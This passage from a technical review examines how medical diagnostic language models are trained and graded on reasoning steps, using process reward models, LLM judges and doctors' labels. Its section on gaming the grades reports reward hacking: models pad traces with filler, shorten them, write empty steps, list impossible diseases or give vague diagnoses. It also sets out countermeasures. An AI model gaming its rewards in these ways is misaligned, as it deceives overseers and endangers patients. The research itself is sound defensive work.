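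A separate checker compares each trace with the specification in three stages. The first checks whether the findings are faithful to the case and properly organised, the second whether the causal chain is valid, and the third whether the conclusion explains the findings and rules out the alternatives. A language model matches phrases in the trace to entries in the specification, and a lookup answers the structured questions. If an early stage fails, the teacher repairs it and the diagnostic model continues from there, which can expose later errors that a grader who stops at the first mistake would miss. In the embolism trace, the checker should catch the error about the swollen calf and the narrow differential. It would catch the missed allergy only if the specification covered contrast safety.

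Zhang and colleagues had experts audit 1,500 scenarios from the clinical part of the project and a parallel part on industrial faults. On the clinical scenarios, the checker accepted 5.1% that it should have rejected and rejected 8.0% that it should have accepted. It found the earliest failing stage 84.6% of the time. These are the best figures in this section, but the checker had the intended diagnosis and worked with cases built to fit its own specification.

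Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained 8-billion-parameter model on DDXPlus, a large set of synthetic patients. It got the whole reasoning path right in 70.2% of cases, against 64.8% for the same model trained only to imitate the checked scenarios. Its diagnostic accuracy was barely higher, at 79.8% against 78.9%. On 100 real case reports, experts judged 64% of its paths correct, compared with 57% for the imitation-trained version. With only 100 cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. The method still needs experts to write and maintain the specification, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it works for conditions the specification doesn't cover.

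### Judges on real cases

Real hospital cases are messier than exam questions and synthetic patients. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 40 real paediatric urology cases from a collection called UroReason. A small model, Qwen3-4B, recommended the next clinical step for each patient and explained its reasoning, which the team split into 305 segments. A urologist with more than 25 years' experience and a junior physician labelled 160 segments correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain, meaning vague, overconfident or only partly true. The team counted both incorrect and uncertain segments as problematic, because a doctor shouldn't trust either without review.

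Eight language models then graded the same segments, given the case but no reference answer. The table gives their error recall (the share of problematic segments they rejected) and their results on 916 steps from olympiad-level mathematics. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how far a doctor could rely on a model's approval.

| Judge | Sound segments accepted | Error recall, urology | Error recall, mathematics | Share of accepted urology segments that were sound |
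|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82% | 43% | 86% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 41% | 46% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93% | 28% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 | 99% | 23% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 21% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% | 15% | 22% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98% | 10% | 54% | 55% |
| Qwen3-30B | 96% | 4% | 31% | 52% |

About 52% of all the segments were sound, and the segments Qwen3-30B approved were sound at about the same rate, so its approval was uninformative. Among segments approved by the best judges, the share rose to around 62%. A PRM trained on labels like these would learn to approve almost anything that sounds medical.

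Every judge did worse in urology than in mathematics, but the drop varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini's error recall halved, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by only five points. Four of the eight judges missed most of the errors in mathematics too, so medicine isn't the whole problem. Kohli and colleagues suggest that plausible reasoning is harder to tell from correct reasoning in open-ended medical problems. In one trace, a model assessed a patient with past testicular pain and a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum). It used real facts from the case and sensibly found no sign of an emergency, then concluded that no more imaging was needed. The physicians marked that conclusion incorrect because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound to track testicular size.

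The judges' instructions may explain part of the result. They allowed only "correct" or "incorrect" as answers and didn't say to reject vague or incomplete statements, which made up nearly half of the problematic group. But a judge that rejected all 74 incorrect segments and accepted all 71 uncertain ones would have had an error recall of 51%, and all eight judges scored lower. GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 63 problematic segments, so it must have accepted at least 11 incorrect ones.

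The study also covers only one specialty and text written by one small model, and most of the judges were small or inexpensive models working from a single fixed prompt. Stronger judges with access to medical literature might do much better.

Kohli and colleagues propose using a language model only to decide whether earlier segments support a later one. A fixed algorithm then checks whether each segment traces back to the facts of the case. Across four of the models, this raised the share of errors caught to 51–64% but lowered the share of sound segments accepted to 52–59%, so doctors would have to recheck nearly half of the sound segments. The algorithm also checks only whether segments are supported within the trace, so a claim can pass because it follows from an earlier false one.

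These results may be consistent with the 0.71 correlation for Med-PRM. That judge had the literature and the correct answer to a question with only one, while the urology judges had to work out what good care was on their own. In MedThink-Bench, a judge with reference steps agreed with experts far more closely than one without them. I think current judges are much better at comparing a step with a reference than at assessing it unaided, and in routine clinical work there is often no reference.

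### Deciding when a judge may replace a doctor

The REACT-AI protocol from Agha and colleagues sets a pass mark for the machine judges before anyone has seen the results. Their scores on 180 answers must agree with human examiners' scores, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.60, which counts large disagreements more heavily than near misses, and an intraclass correlation above 0.75. If the judges fail on one of the 13 skills, people keep scoring that skill, and if they fail on many, the team adds cases and recalibrates.

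Agha and colleagues report ordinary correlation but base no decisions on it, because a judge that scores every answer one point too high can still correlate perfectly with doctors. Med-PRM's comparison with experts relied on correlation alone. Agha and colleagues' protocol also bars models from judging answers from their own model family, since earlier work found that self-preference shifted scores by as much as 10 points on one medical benchmark.

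Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest kappa of the urology judges, about 0.31 when calculated from the published rates, so a threshold of 0.60 would have excluded them all. But a judge can pass the threshold and still be unsafe. Suppose doctors find 100 wrong steps among 1,000, and ten of those are missed safety checks, as in the case of the woman with the contrast allergy. A judge that flags 80 of the other 90 errors and 20 sound steps, but none of the ten missed safety checks, would still pass with a kappa of 0.78.

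A project that trains on step labels could adapt the protocol as follows:

1. Collect traces from the diagnostic model that the judge will grade. Choose some at random and add others that are likely to contain dangerous errors. Planted errors shouldn't make up the whole test.
2. Have two doctors grade every step independently, without seeing the judge's labels or the final diagnosis. If they agree poorly with each other, improve the grading instructions before testing any judge.
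3. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and reference material, using separate cases for any tuning. Give it only what it will have in real use.
4. Set the pass marks in advance. As well as kappa, they should cover error recall and false alarms for each important type of error.
5. Let the judge take over only the types of error on which it passes, and leave the rest to doctors.
6. Keep sending doctors a random sample of the judge's labels, including steps it approved. Repeat the full test whenever the judge or the diagnostic model changes.

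The fourth step determines how many cases the test needs. To be 95% confident that a judge catches at least 90% of missed safety checks, doctors have to find about 30 missed checks and the judge has to flag all of them. UroReason has 74 incorrect segments in total, across all kinds of error, and Med-PRM's comparison used only six questions.

An automated judge could probably qualify to check the findings in the embolism trace against the record, because the record shows whether the patient's calf was swollen. Doctors should keep grading decisions about contrast scans for patients with a recorded allergy until a judge has passed a test on enough of those cases.

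## Training the diagnostic model on the grades

Step labels affect the diagnostic model only when developers train it on them or use them to choose among its traces. The most direct method is to train the model to imitate traces that doctors have corrected. Most other methods rely on a process reward model (PRM), which takes much less of doctors' time per trace but lets the diagnostic model exploit the PRM's mistakes.

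### Fine-tuning on corrected steps

Fine-tuning raises the probability that a language model will produce each token in a set of example traces. For the pulmonary embolism case, a doctor would delete the swollen calf from step 2, add pneumonia and a collapsed lung to step 3, and start step 4 by asking what happened when the woman last had contrast. The model then trains on the corrected trace. This needs no PRM and fairly few examples, but rewriting a trace takes a doctor longer than grading it. The training also leaves out the model's original mistakes, so the model learns what a good trace looks like but not which habits to drop.

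Training a model to imitate well-organised traces can greatly improve its diagnoses. *MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 712 real psychiatric records that psychiatrists had labelled with one of 76 disorders. Before fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model named both the disorder and its broader category correctly for 11.0% of patients. Fine-tuning on cases without staged reasoning raised this to 40.1%. Fine-tuning on traces that sorted the symptoms, listed candidate disorders and then compared them raised it to 62.5%, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 58.2%.

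No doctor labelled the training cases, though. DeepSeek-R1 chose a diagnosis for each of about 15,000 hospital cases, using a knowledge base that psychiatrists had helped to write. It then rewrote each case to fit that diagnosis, following instructions to remove symptoms that didn't belong and invent any missing core criteria. In the embolism case, this would mean adding the swollen calf to the woman's record. The test used real records, so the gain is genuine, but the model learned from cases that fit their diagnoses much more closely than real ones do.

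Imitation can also make a model worse on unfamiliar cases. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, fine-tuned models on reference explanations for questions about medical images. One 8-billion-parameter model improved from 28.8% to 29.8% on tests from the same sources as its training questions, but fell from 25.6% to 24.9% on five unfamiliar tests. The trade-off was larger when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. The model then reached 34.2% on the familiar tests and 25.1% on the unfamiliar ones, compared with 29.4% and 28.9% with reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning is therefore best for a model that can't yet write traces in the required format, or one that will be used on patients much like those in its training cases.

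### Training the PRM

A PRM trains on the same loss as for averaged labels, called cross-entropy, added up over all K steps of a trace:

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is the label of step i (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and rᵢ is the PRM's probability that the step is correct. Suppose a partly trained PRM gives the six steps of the embolism trace scores of 0.98, 0.30, 0.60, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.97, and the doctor marked steps 2, 3 and 4 incorrect. The three correct steps together add about 0.10 to the loss. Steps 2, 3 and 4 add 0.36, 0.92 and 0.51, bringing the total to 1.89. Training therefore corrects the PRM most strongly on step 3, because it gave the narrow differential a 0.60 probability of being correct.

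The loss doesn't account for how harmful each error is. The missed allergy at step 4 is the most dangerous error, but it adds less to the loss than the narrow differential because the PRM already scores that step as probably wrong. Developers who have collected severity grades can weight each term by severity, so that missing a serious error raises the loss more than missing a minor one.

### Choosing among several traces

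To rank whole traces, developers have to turn the step scores into a single number. The minimum for the embolism trace is 0.30, the score of the invented calf. The product is much lower:

0.98 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.065

If the scores are accurate and errors are independent, the product of the step scores is the probability that every step is correct. But the product penalises long traces. Twenty steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.36, the same as a three-step trace with two steps at 0.95 and one at 0.40, so a careful work-up would tie with a short one that probably contains a mistake. The minimum score separates the two traces, at 0.95 and 0.40, but it ignores every step except the worst. A trace with one step at 0.30 therefore scores the same as a trace with every step at 0.30. Yun and colleagues use the minimum for Med-PRM.

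If each trace has a single score, developers can have the model diagnose the same patient several times and use the scores to choose an answer. For example, three traces might reach diagnosis A, with scores of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, while one reaches diagnosis B with a score of 0.80.

| Rule | Support for A | Support for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 traces | 1 trace | A |
| Weighted vote (sum of scores) | 1.05 | 0.80 | A |
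| Best single trace | 0.40 | 0.80 | B |

Picking the best trace makes sense if the PRM is reliable, since three weak arguments for A don't make a strong one. If the PRM is noisy, a weighted vote is safer, because the 0.80 could be a fluke, and flukes become more likely with more traces. Voting does require software to recognise when two answers mean the same thing, which is trivial for multiple-choice questions but harder for free-text diagnoses.

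PRMs trained on human labels can be good at choosing among solutions, at least in mathematics. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem for a set of competition problems. Its choice was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single solution.

Selection is a sensible first use for a PRM because it leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, and developers can switch it off if it works badly. However, each diagnosis takes as much computation as generating all the traces, and selection can't help if none of them is sound.

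### Training on the best traces

Developers can avoid generating many traces per patient by training the model to write a good one on the first try. During training, the model writes several traces for each case, the PRM scores them, and the model trains on those with the highest scores. If traces with a lowest step score below 0.5 were excluded, the model would not train on any of the embolism trace, including its three sound steps.

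Yun and colleagues tried this with Med-PRM, leaving out questions that the model always answered correctly. Afterwards, a single trace from the model was right on 67.2% of MedQA questions, down from 68.8%. With a weighted vote over 64 traces, the new model scored 79.2%, compared with 78.2% for the original. Nearly all of the gain they report, more than ten points over the original model, came from the vote. The training may have made good traces easier for the PRM to recognise without making them more common, but the differences are small enough that it may have done very little.

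This method is stable and takes little compute, because the model trains on a fixed set of text. It suits a model that already writes some good traces for most cases. It can't teach a check that the model never makes. If no trace includes a question about the contrast reaction, there is no example to keep, and a doctor has to write the missing step.

### Training on pairs of continuations

Preference training uses two continuations from the same point, one better than the other. For the embolism case, both could start from the first three steps. The good continuation asks about the earlier contrast reaction, and the bad one orders the scan straight away. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

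L = −log σ(β [log(π(g)/π₀(g)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here g and b are the good and bad continuations, π is the probability the model being trained assigns to each, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model assigns, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good continuation and halves that of the bad one, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

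Because everything before step 4 is the same, the comparison concerns only the decision the doctor objected to. A doctor who rewrites a faulty step also creates a pair without extra work, with the original as the bad continuation and the correction as the good one. I would choose this method for a project with a few thousand corrections and no reliable PRM. Its main limit is that the pairs come from an earlier version of the model and become less relevant as the model stops making those mistakes.

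Little evidence comes from medicine. Jung and colleagues cite one example, Med-REFL, which derives its preferences from values computed on a tree of possible reasoning paths. They object that it compares whole traces, so the training doesn't directly correct the step that failed.

### Reinforcement learning and the faulty step

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new traces and training on their scores. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of traces for the same case and compares their rewards R:

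A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the advantage. If it is positive, training makes every token in the trace more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

Suppose the model writes four traces for the woman with the embolism. All four reach the right diagnosis, and three contain no errors. Under outcome supervision, all four get a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Adding the average step label to each reward gives the flawed trace 1 + 3/6 = 1.5 and the others 2, so the flawed trace's advantage is −1.73. Training then makes that whole trace less likely, including its accurate list of findings at step 1 and its correct reading of the scan.

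To send the penalty to the faulty steps, Jung and colleagues developed an algorithm called MRPO. When the final answer is wrong, step k of a K-step trace gets its own advantage:

- for a wrong step, −exp(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)) × |A|
- for a sound step, +|A|

Earlier errors therefore get larger penalties. If the scan had shown pneumonia and no clot, and the model had reported this accurately at step 5 but still concluded embolism, then with an ordinary advantage of −1 the credit would change as follows.

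| Step | GRPO | MRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the findings | −1 | +1 |
| 2. Adds a swollen calf | −1 | −2.23 |
| 3. Considers embolism and nothing else | −1 | −1.82 |
| 4. Orders the scan without mentioning the allergy | −1 | −1.49 |
| 5. Reads the scan correctly | −1 | +1 |
| 6. Concludes embolism | −1 | −1 |

The reason for focusing on early errors is that they seem to cause later ones. In traces from four models answering questions about medical images, Jung and colleagues found that the earlier the first wrong step came, the more often the answer was wrong and the more of the remaining steps failed, a pattern they call a failure cascade. Part of this pattern may come from how the steps were labeled, because a step also counted as valid if it helped to derive the correct answer, and steps in a trace heading to a wrong answer are less likely to do that. Hard questions could also produce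 both early errors and wrong answers.

Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 13,381 questions. GPT-5-mini labelled each reasoning step, given the correct answer and a reference explanation. Its labels agreed well with one medical student's on 355 steps (kappa 0.71). The GRPO models used for comparison received the same step labels, averaged over the trace, so the experiment tests how to assign credit across steps, not whether step labels help.

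MRPO raised average accuracy on eight tests by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points over GRPO, to between 26.8% and 31.9%. These gains are small, and each model was trained only once. On the three tests from familiar sources, MRPO got 1,167 questions right that GRPO had got wrong, and 1,024 wrong that GRPO had got right.

The effect on reasoning looks larger. Before training, 58.6% of first errors came in the first two-fifths of the trace. GRPO lowered this to 21.6% and MRPO to 13.4%. But GPT-5-mini also did this grading, and a model can learn to score well with a particular judge. When GPT-5.4 graded the traces instead, the figures were 24.1% for GRPO and 19.4% for MRPO, which cuts MRPO's lead from 8.2 points to 4.7.

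Jung and colleagues also tried four other ways of penalising wrong steps on two of the models, including penalising every wrong step equally. All four did worse than ordinary GRPO. Jung and colleagues attribute the exponential formula's better results to its emphasis on early errors, but its penalties are also at least as large as the equal ones at every position, so the size of the penalties may matter as much as that emphasis.

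MRPO has a serious drawback for the embolism case. When the final answer is right, it doesn't adjust the reward for individual steps, on the grounds that any errors can't have mattered much. The invented detail about the calf and the missed allergy would lower the trace's total reward but get no penalty of their own. When Jung and colleagues applied the adjustment to every trace, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on one model and 1.8 on the other. They measured only final answers in that comparison, and a hospital might well accept losing a point of accuracy in exchange for fewer unsafe scans.

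The quality of the grader matters more than the formula. When the grader was Med-PRM, which can't process images, one model's score fell from 26.8% before training to 24.3% after it. GPT-5-mini graded roughly 107,000 traces for one of the models, at a cost of about $215. At ten minutes a trace, doctors would need almost 18,000 hours to grade that many, which would cost about $2.7 million at $150 an hour.

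### Rewards for stages and actions

Sun and colleagues avoid judging individual sentences by rewarding the conclusion of each stage. After fine-tuning, their psychiatric model trains on

R = α₁R_category + α₂R_list + α₃R_diagnosis

The first term is 1 if the model picks the right broad category, and the last is 1 if the final diagnosis is right. The middle term depends on the position i of the correct disorder in the model's list of candidates:

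R_list = 1 − (i − 1)/4 if i is 4 or less, and 0 otherwise

The weights on the three reward terms shift during training from 2:1:1 to 1:2:1 and then 1:1:2. Suppose the model picks the right category and ranks the right disorder second, but settles on the wrong one. It scores 1 for the category, 0.75 for the ranking and 0 for the final diagnosis. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, its reward is 0.69 in the first phase and 0.44 in the last, so the model gets less credit for being nearly right as training goes on.

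Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 62.5% to 65.9%, and the shifting weights raised it to 67.1%. The last improvement amounts to about nine of the 712 patients. Sun and colleagues report that fixed equal weights made training erratic, so the main benefit of shifting the weights may be stability. Most of the improvement over the original model had already come from fine-tuning.

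These rewards need no step labels, because software can work out all three terms from the known diagnosis. But they depend only on the model's conclusions. The swollen calf would not lower the reward, and a list containing only embolism would get full marks, though adding alternatives after it would not lower the reward either and gives the model some protection if its first choice is wrong.

A slightly different formula can discourage a full differential. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reward a list of candidates in pathology cases by

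R = e^(−i/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−j/τ)

where i is again the position of the correct diagnosis, the sum runs over every position in the list, and τ is 0.8 at the first stage. Embolism alone would earn 1. Embolism followed by pneumonia and a collapsed lung would earn 0.73. The weights always add up to 1, so the expected reward for a list is a weighted average of its candidates' probabilities, which can never exceed the probability of the likeliest one. Under this term, the best policy is always to name a single diagnosis. A separate bonus of 0.1, for ordering tests that would distinguish the candidates, makes a longer list worthwhile only when the model is unsure.

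Other recent methods try to value each action by what it contributes. An outcome reward treats a short work-up and a needlessly long one identically, so *CDPR* (2026) scores each test order by its long-term diagnostic value. *FaithMed* (2026) compares steps that the model took in similar situations. *C-MIG* (2026) scores a step by how likely a frozen model is to find the correct answer, so it doesn't need a stronger model as judge. But *C-MIG* would probably give the invented calf a good score, as sampled continuations would.

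### How models game the grades

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the reward, including text that exploits flaws in the scoring. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. It is a particular problem for step rewards because the model can earn one at each step of its reasoning.

One form is padding. Suppose the model extends the embolism trace with six sentences that accurately restate the findings, and the PRM gives each 0.97. The average score rises from 0.70 to 0.84 and the sum from 4.2 to 10.0, although the three errors remain. The minimum stays at 0.30 and the product falls slightly. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports this pattern in training with ordinary PRMs, where the reward climbed quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell.

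Models can game rewards for coverage in the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for covering the points in human critiques. The model learned to write far too many critiques. When the researchers also penalised irrelevant points, it eventually learned to repeat the same critique. Mu and colleagues' rewards for covering a graph of evidence could have a similar problem.

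*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a simple countermeasure for a mathematics problem. The model loses 0.3 if the grader flags circular reasoning, but an exact answer earns full reward regardless of the steps. Exempting exact answers is reasonable in mathematics, but in medicine it would restore full reward to the embolism trace.

Models can also write too little. When each wrong step carried a fixed penalty, one of Jung and colleagues' models shortened its traces to an average of 1.4 steps, because writing fewer steps gave it fewer chances to be penalized. Their own reward therefore penalizes traces with fewer than four steps or more than ten. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites other studies in which models added many correct but unnecessary steps or used extremely few, without giving better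 answers.

Even with a length limit, the model can fill those steps with safe, empty statements. Cheng and colleagues saw models in mathematics learn to write only preliminary thoughts and never solve the problem. Some wrote just "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", which the PRM scored highly because its score for a step didn't account for whether any more steps followed. A medical equivalent would be "The patient's symptoms require careful evaluation." A doctor can't mark that incorrect, so a trace made up of such sentences could have an excellent minimum score. The best defence is probably to give no credit to steps that don't advance the diagnosis, and to check separately that the necessary steps are present.

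It is harder to detect when a PRM rewards confident style. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if a PRM rewards steps that look plausible, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. This is not an experimental result, but it is plausible in medicine, where doctors may themselves be reluctant to edit fluent text. Developers could test for it by wording the same step hesitantly and confidently and comparing the PRM's scores.

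Hua and colleagues found that models also used tricks specific to diagnosis. Models added rare diseases to the list for every case to raise the chance of a match, even diseases that a patient of that sex could not have. They also gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The team subtracts 0.3 for diagnoses that contradict the case or basic medical knowledge. To catch vague ones, it compares each diagnosis with the alternatives listed in the original case report. A model that answered "cardiopulmonary disease" would lose credit because the term matches pneumonia and a collapsed lung as well as embolism.

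### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

Problems like these helped persuade the Chinese company DeepSeek to abandon PRMs while training its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automated labels may be poor and manual ones don't scale. Third, a PRM inevitably leads to reward gaming, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the training process. DeepSeek found that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers, but that their benefits are limited compared with the extra computing they need in large-scale reinforcement learning. The company gave no figures for these experiments and said its failures don't show that the approach can't work.

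Defining steps is less of a problem in diagnosis than in mathematics, because medical records and test orders provide reasonable units. Judging the steps is harder, as the doctors' own disagreements show. DeepSeek could fall back on rewarding right answers, but these are a much weaker sign of sound reasoning in medicine than in mathematics.

In reply, Cheng and colleagues blame reward gaming on the standard practice of crediting each step with the sum of all rewards from that point on. With the embolism trace's scores, step 1 would get 4.20 and step 6 only 0.97, mostly because more steps follow step 1. Adding steps therefore increases the credit earlier steps get. Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum, so every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score, and later steps get nothing. In the embolism trace, steps 1 and 2 would get 0.30 each.

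When the model was trained with the sum, its performance collapsed after 25 updates. Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 updates and reached the same accuracy as training on checked answers in about 30% as many updates. On the main model, the minimum and checked answers both averaged 48.3% across five mathematics tests, calculated from the individual test scores. Combining step rewards with checked answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. Almost all of that improvement came from one test, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, while the average of the other four rose by less than a percentage point. The combination also beat checked answers alone on two other models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

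The same experiments support part of DeepSeek's case. Whenever Cheng and colleagues trained a model on PRM scores alone, it eventually gamed the scores, after about 270 updates in the run they describe. They call this inevitable with current PRMs. Training on checked answers as well delayed or prevented the problem in their main runs. But when they doubled the weight of the step rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates of the first ones. Marking those solutions wrong hardly helped, because the model began repeating itself in ways the detector missed.

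Crediting only the worst step is also a particular problem in medicine, where errors can be unrelated. The missed allergy comes after the invented calf finding, so under the strict rule training would not correct it until the model had stopped inventing the finding. Cheng and colleagues use a softer version that spreads some weight to other low scores. With their settings and the scores above, about 70% of the weight would fall on the calf finding and 26% on the scan order.

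Other remedies tie step rewards more closely to the outcome. *Linking Process to Outcome* reports that its version kept training stable where ordinary PRMs failed, and the survey lists a programming method that bases the reward for reasoning on the result of running the code. Both methods work best when the outcome is a good test of the reasoning. A medical version would catch a model that pads its reasoning and gets the diagnosis wrong, but it would miss one that gets the diagnosis right while repeatedly ignoring allergies.

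Someone has to keep reading the traces during training to catch mistakes that the PRM misses. Developers could pause training at regular intervals, have two doctors each grade 50 new traces without seeing the PRM's scores, and stop if the scores have risen while the doctors' grades have not. At ten minutes a trace, each check would take about 17 hours of doctors' time and cost about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The doctors' grades would also provide new labels for retraining the PRM on the recent mistakes it missed.

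## Testing whether diagnosis and reasoning improved

A developer could test what doctors' step grades add by training three copies of one diagnostic model on the same cases with the same amount of computing. One copy would learn only from whether its final diagnoses were right. The other two would also learn from labels on the same reasoning steps, assigned by a language model for one copy and by doctors for the other. Doctors would then grade all three copies' diagnoses and reasoning steps on new patients, without knowing which copy had produced them. This would separate the effect of using step labels from the effect of having doctors assign them.

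Giving both copies of the model equal computing still favors the one trained on doctors' labels, because the comparison leaves out the doctors' wages. Machine labels are so much cheaper that doctors' labels have to be much better to be worth buying.

The closest experiments to this design each cover only part of it. Some test the PRM but leave out the diagnostic model, while others train the diagnostic model but have a language model apply the grades.

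### Physician review and the PRM

The most direct evidence on doctors' labels comes from MedPRMBench. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 6,870 questions, each with a sound trace and a corrupted one. They trained a second version on the same questions without the physicians' corrections, using the construction software's original labels. They ran both versions three times and tested them on 6,500 other questions.

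| Result on the test set | With physician review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged (error recall) | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Sound steps accepted in corrupted traces | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| Clean traces with at least one false alarm | 2.1% | 5.6% |

Physician review raised error recall by 6.55 points and cut false alarms on clean traces by more than half. The model, questions and training recipe were the same, so the doctors' corrections are the likely cause. But the physicians were correcting a list of planted errors rather than grading from scratch, and the test labels had gone through the same review as the training labels. A PRM trained on reviewed labels could therefore score higher on this test by learning the reviewers' habits as well as their medical knowledge.

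Even with review, the PRM was weak at catching some of the most dangerous mistakes. It caught 86.4% of invented findings and 84.9% of narrow differentials, but only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of skipped prerequisites. In the pulmonary embolism trace, it would probably flag the swollen calf and the missing alternatives, but it could easily pass the contrast scan, the only error the doctor graded as serious. A skipped check adds no false statement to the trace, so the PRM has to detect that a step is missing.

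The planted errors may also be recognizable from their wording alone. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier that saw one step at a time, without the patient's case or the rest of the trace. When they matched wrong and sound steps for length and position, it ranked a wrong step as more suspicious than a sound one about 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so some of the errors must be worded differently from sound steps.

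In a more worrying test, they replaced each patient case with an unrelated one and left the traces unchanged. A doctor would now reject many of the steps because they describe a different patient, but the PRM gave 96.7% of the steps the same label as before. Its labels seem to depend mostly on how a step reads and how it fits the rest of the trace, and hardly at all on whether it matches the patient. Such a PRM might catch an invented finding that contradicts another step, but the swollen calf contradicts nothing in the trace and makes the diagnosis more plausible, so detecting it requires checking the patient's record.

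### Reading error recall with false alarms

A grader can achieve perfect error recall by rejecting every step. The table shows how several graders performed on the corrupted traces in MedPRMBench. The last column applies their rates to a more realistic set of traces in which only 10% of the steps are wrong.

| Grader | Error recall | Sound steps flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
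| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 84.1% | 10% |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 60.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 30.9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 25.7% | 25% |
| PRM trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 4.8% | 64% |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 3.6% | 23% |

QwQ-32B has the best error recall, but it is useless as a grader because its flags would be right 10% of the time, no better than flagging steps at random. GPT-5.4 is much better, but three out of four of its flags would still mark sound steps as errors. In training, these false flags would teach the diagnostic model to avoid good reasoning, and missed errors would teach it to repeat bad steps.

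Even a combined score can hide the trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. A smaller PRM trained on the same data, Qwen3-4B, had almost the same overall score as the 8-billion-parameter version, but it caught more of the errors (83.0% versus 75.7%) and raised false alarms on more of the clean traces (6.0% versus 2.0%). A hospital screening for dangerous omissions might prefer the smaller model, while a developer using the scores as a training reward might prefer the larger.

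Nearly all of the larger PRM's false alarms also occur in traces that contain an error somewhere, where they do less harm. If it flagged 4.8% of sound steps in clean traces, which have about eight steps each, about a third of those traces would have a false alarm, but only 2.0% do.

### Choosing answers with the PRM

Using a PRM to choose between answers helped only slightly. Zheng and colleagues had three 8-billion-parameter models answer 5,456 medical exam questions 64 times each. Weighting each answer's vote by the lowest step score in its reasoning raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and test, by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. Only the largest gain, about 14 questions out of 1,273, remained statistically significant after correction for six comparisons.

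Using the PRM to select a single trace was less accurate than plain voting in five of the six settings, by as much as 5.7 points. The likely cause is that, with 64 traces to choose from, a wrong one could score highest by chance.

Med-PRM, whose labels came from a language model, beat plain voting by 2.4 points on other tests. The two results aren't comparable enough to show that machine labels are better, but they also don't suggest that physician review helps with picking answers. One possible reason is that a model's own wrong answers don't often come from the kinds of error that Zheng and colleagues planted.

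### Training on clinicians' reasoning

Choi and colleagues trained the diagnostic model itself, fine-tuning two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ASCENT's stage-by-stage cases. Physicians had prepared these cases by either reworking rough drafts or revising better ones from DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they trained the same models on exam questions from the same source, with machine-written reasoning that treated each case as a whole.

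They scored the impressions by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's suggestions that were right) with recall R (the share of the reference conditions that it named):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Machine-written reasoning | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, impression only | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 7B, reason then impression | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 32B, impression only | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
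| 32B, reason then impression | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

ASCENT training raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.11. With 305 test problems, each score has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the smaller gains are less certain. Almost all of the improvement was in precision. For the 7-billion-parameter model giving impressions only, precision rose from 0.33 to 0.50 while recall stayed at 0.50. The trained model made fewer wrong suggestions but found no more of the right ones. This improvement wouldn't help with step 3 of the embolism trace, where the model named too few conditions.

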